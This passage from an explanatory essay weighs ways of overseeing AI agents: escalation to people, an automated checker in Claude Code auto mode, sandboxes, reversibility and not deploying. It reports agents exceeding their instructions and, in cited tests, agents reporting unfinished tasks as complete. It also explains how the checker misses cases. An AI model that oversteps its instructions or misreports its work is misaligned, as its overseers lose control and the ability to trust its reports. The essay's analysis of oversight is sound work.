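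Yan's experiment also shows that escalating the right cases to people does not ensure that they decide them well. For a third group, an AI model let eight of the 18 actions through and referred ten to the participants, including all seven excessive ones. Excessive actions made up 70% of what these participants saw, compared with 39% for the group that had to decide on every action. Yet they blocked only 54% of the excessive actions, no better than the other group's 60%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which the agent paused to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupted it. Such questions help when an agent detects its own uncertainty, but labels that are off by one frame would not prompt one.

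A second AI system can check actions as fast as the first one takes them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot mislead it. After repeated refusals, the agent stops and a person takes over. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, this checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. People caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

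The checker did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Anthropic says the checker should not replace careful human review where the stakes are high. The agent and the checker are both versions of Claude, so they may share blind spots.

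Slowing an agent to human speed removes much of its value. One practitioner complained to Salerno and colleagues of having to click something every 10 seconds. If each approval request took 30 seconds to check properly, the agent would work only a quarter of the time. Organisations can reduce the number of requests by letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of an 84% reduction in requests. With that reduction, the agent could work about two-thirds of the time. However, a badly configured sandbox may let harmful actions through unreviewed.

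Limiting a system to reversible actions gives people time to discover mistakes. Programmers already rely on backups and software that stores earlier versions of their files. But fewer actions are reversible than one might expect. Yan's simulated assistant could read bank records and post publicly that the user was travelling, and deleting the post would not make readers forget it. A vineyard robot can safely stop mowing halfway, but nobody can take back what it has sprayed. Undoing a mistake also requires someone to notice it, so reversibility would not have helped with the flies if nobody had reviewed the agent's method.

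The remaining option is not to deploy the system. Baum and colleagues argue that organisations should wait if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight and current technology can't support it. They think the record of deployed agents suggests that it can't yet, citing tests in which agents reported unfinished tasks as complete. The case for waiting is strongest when a system acts quickly, can do irreversible harm and leaves people no independent way to check it.

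Waiting also has drawbacks, which depend on what would happen without the system. A patient with diabetes who would otherwise get no eye examination may be better off with an imperfect automated one. But a researcher who can answer her own messages loses only time if she keeps an AI agent away from confidential manuscripts.
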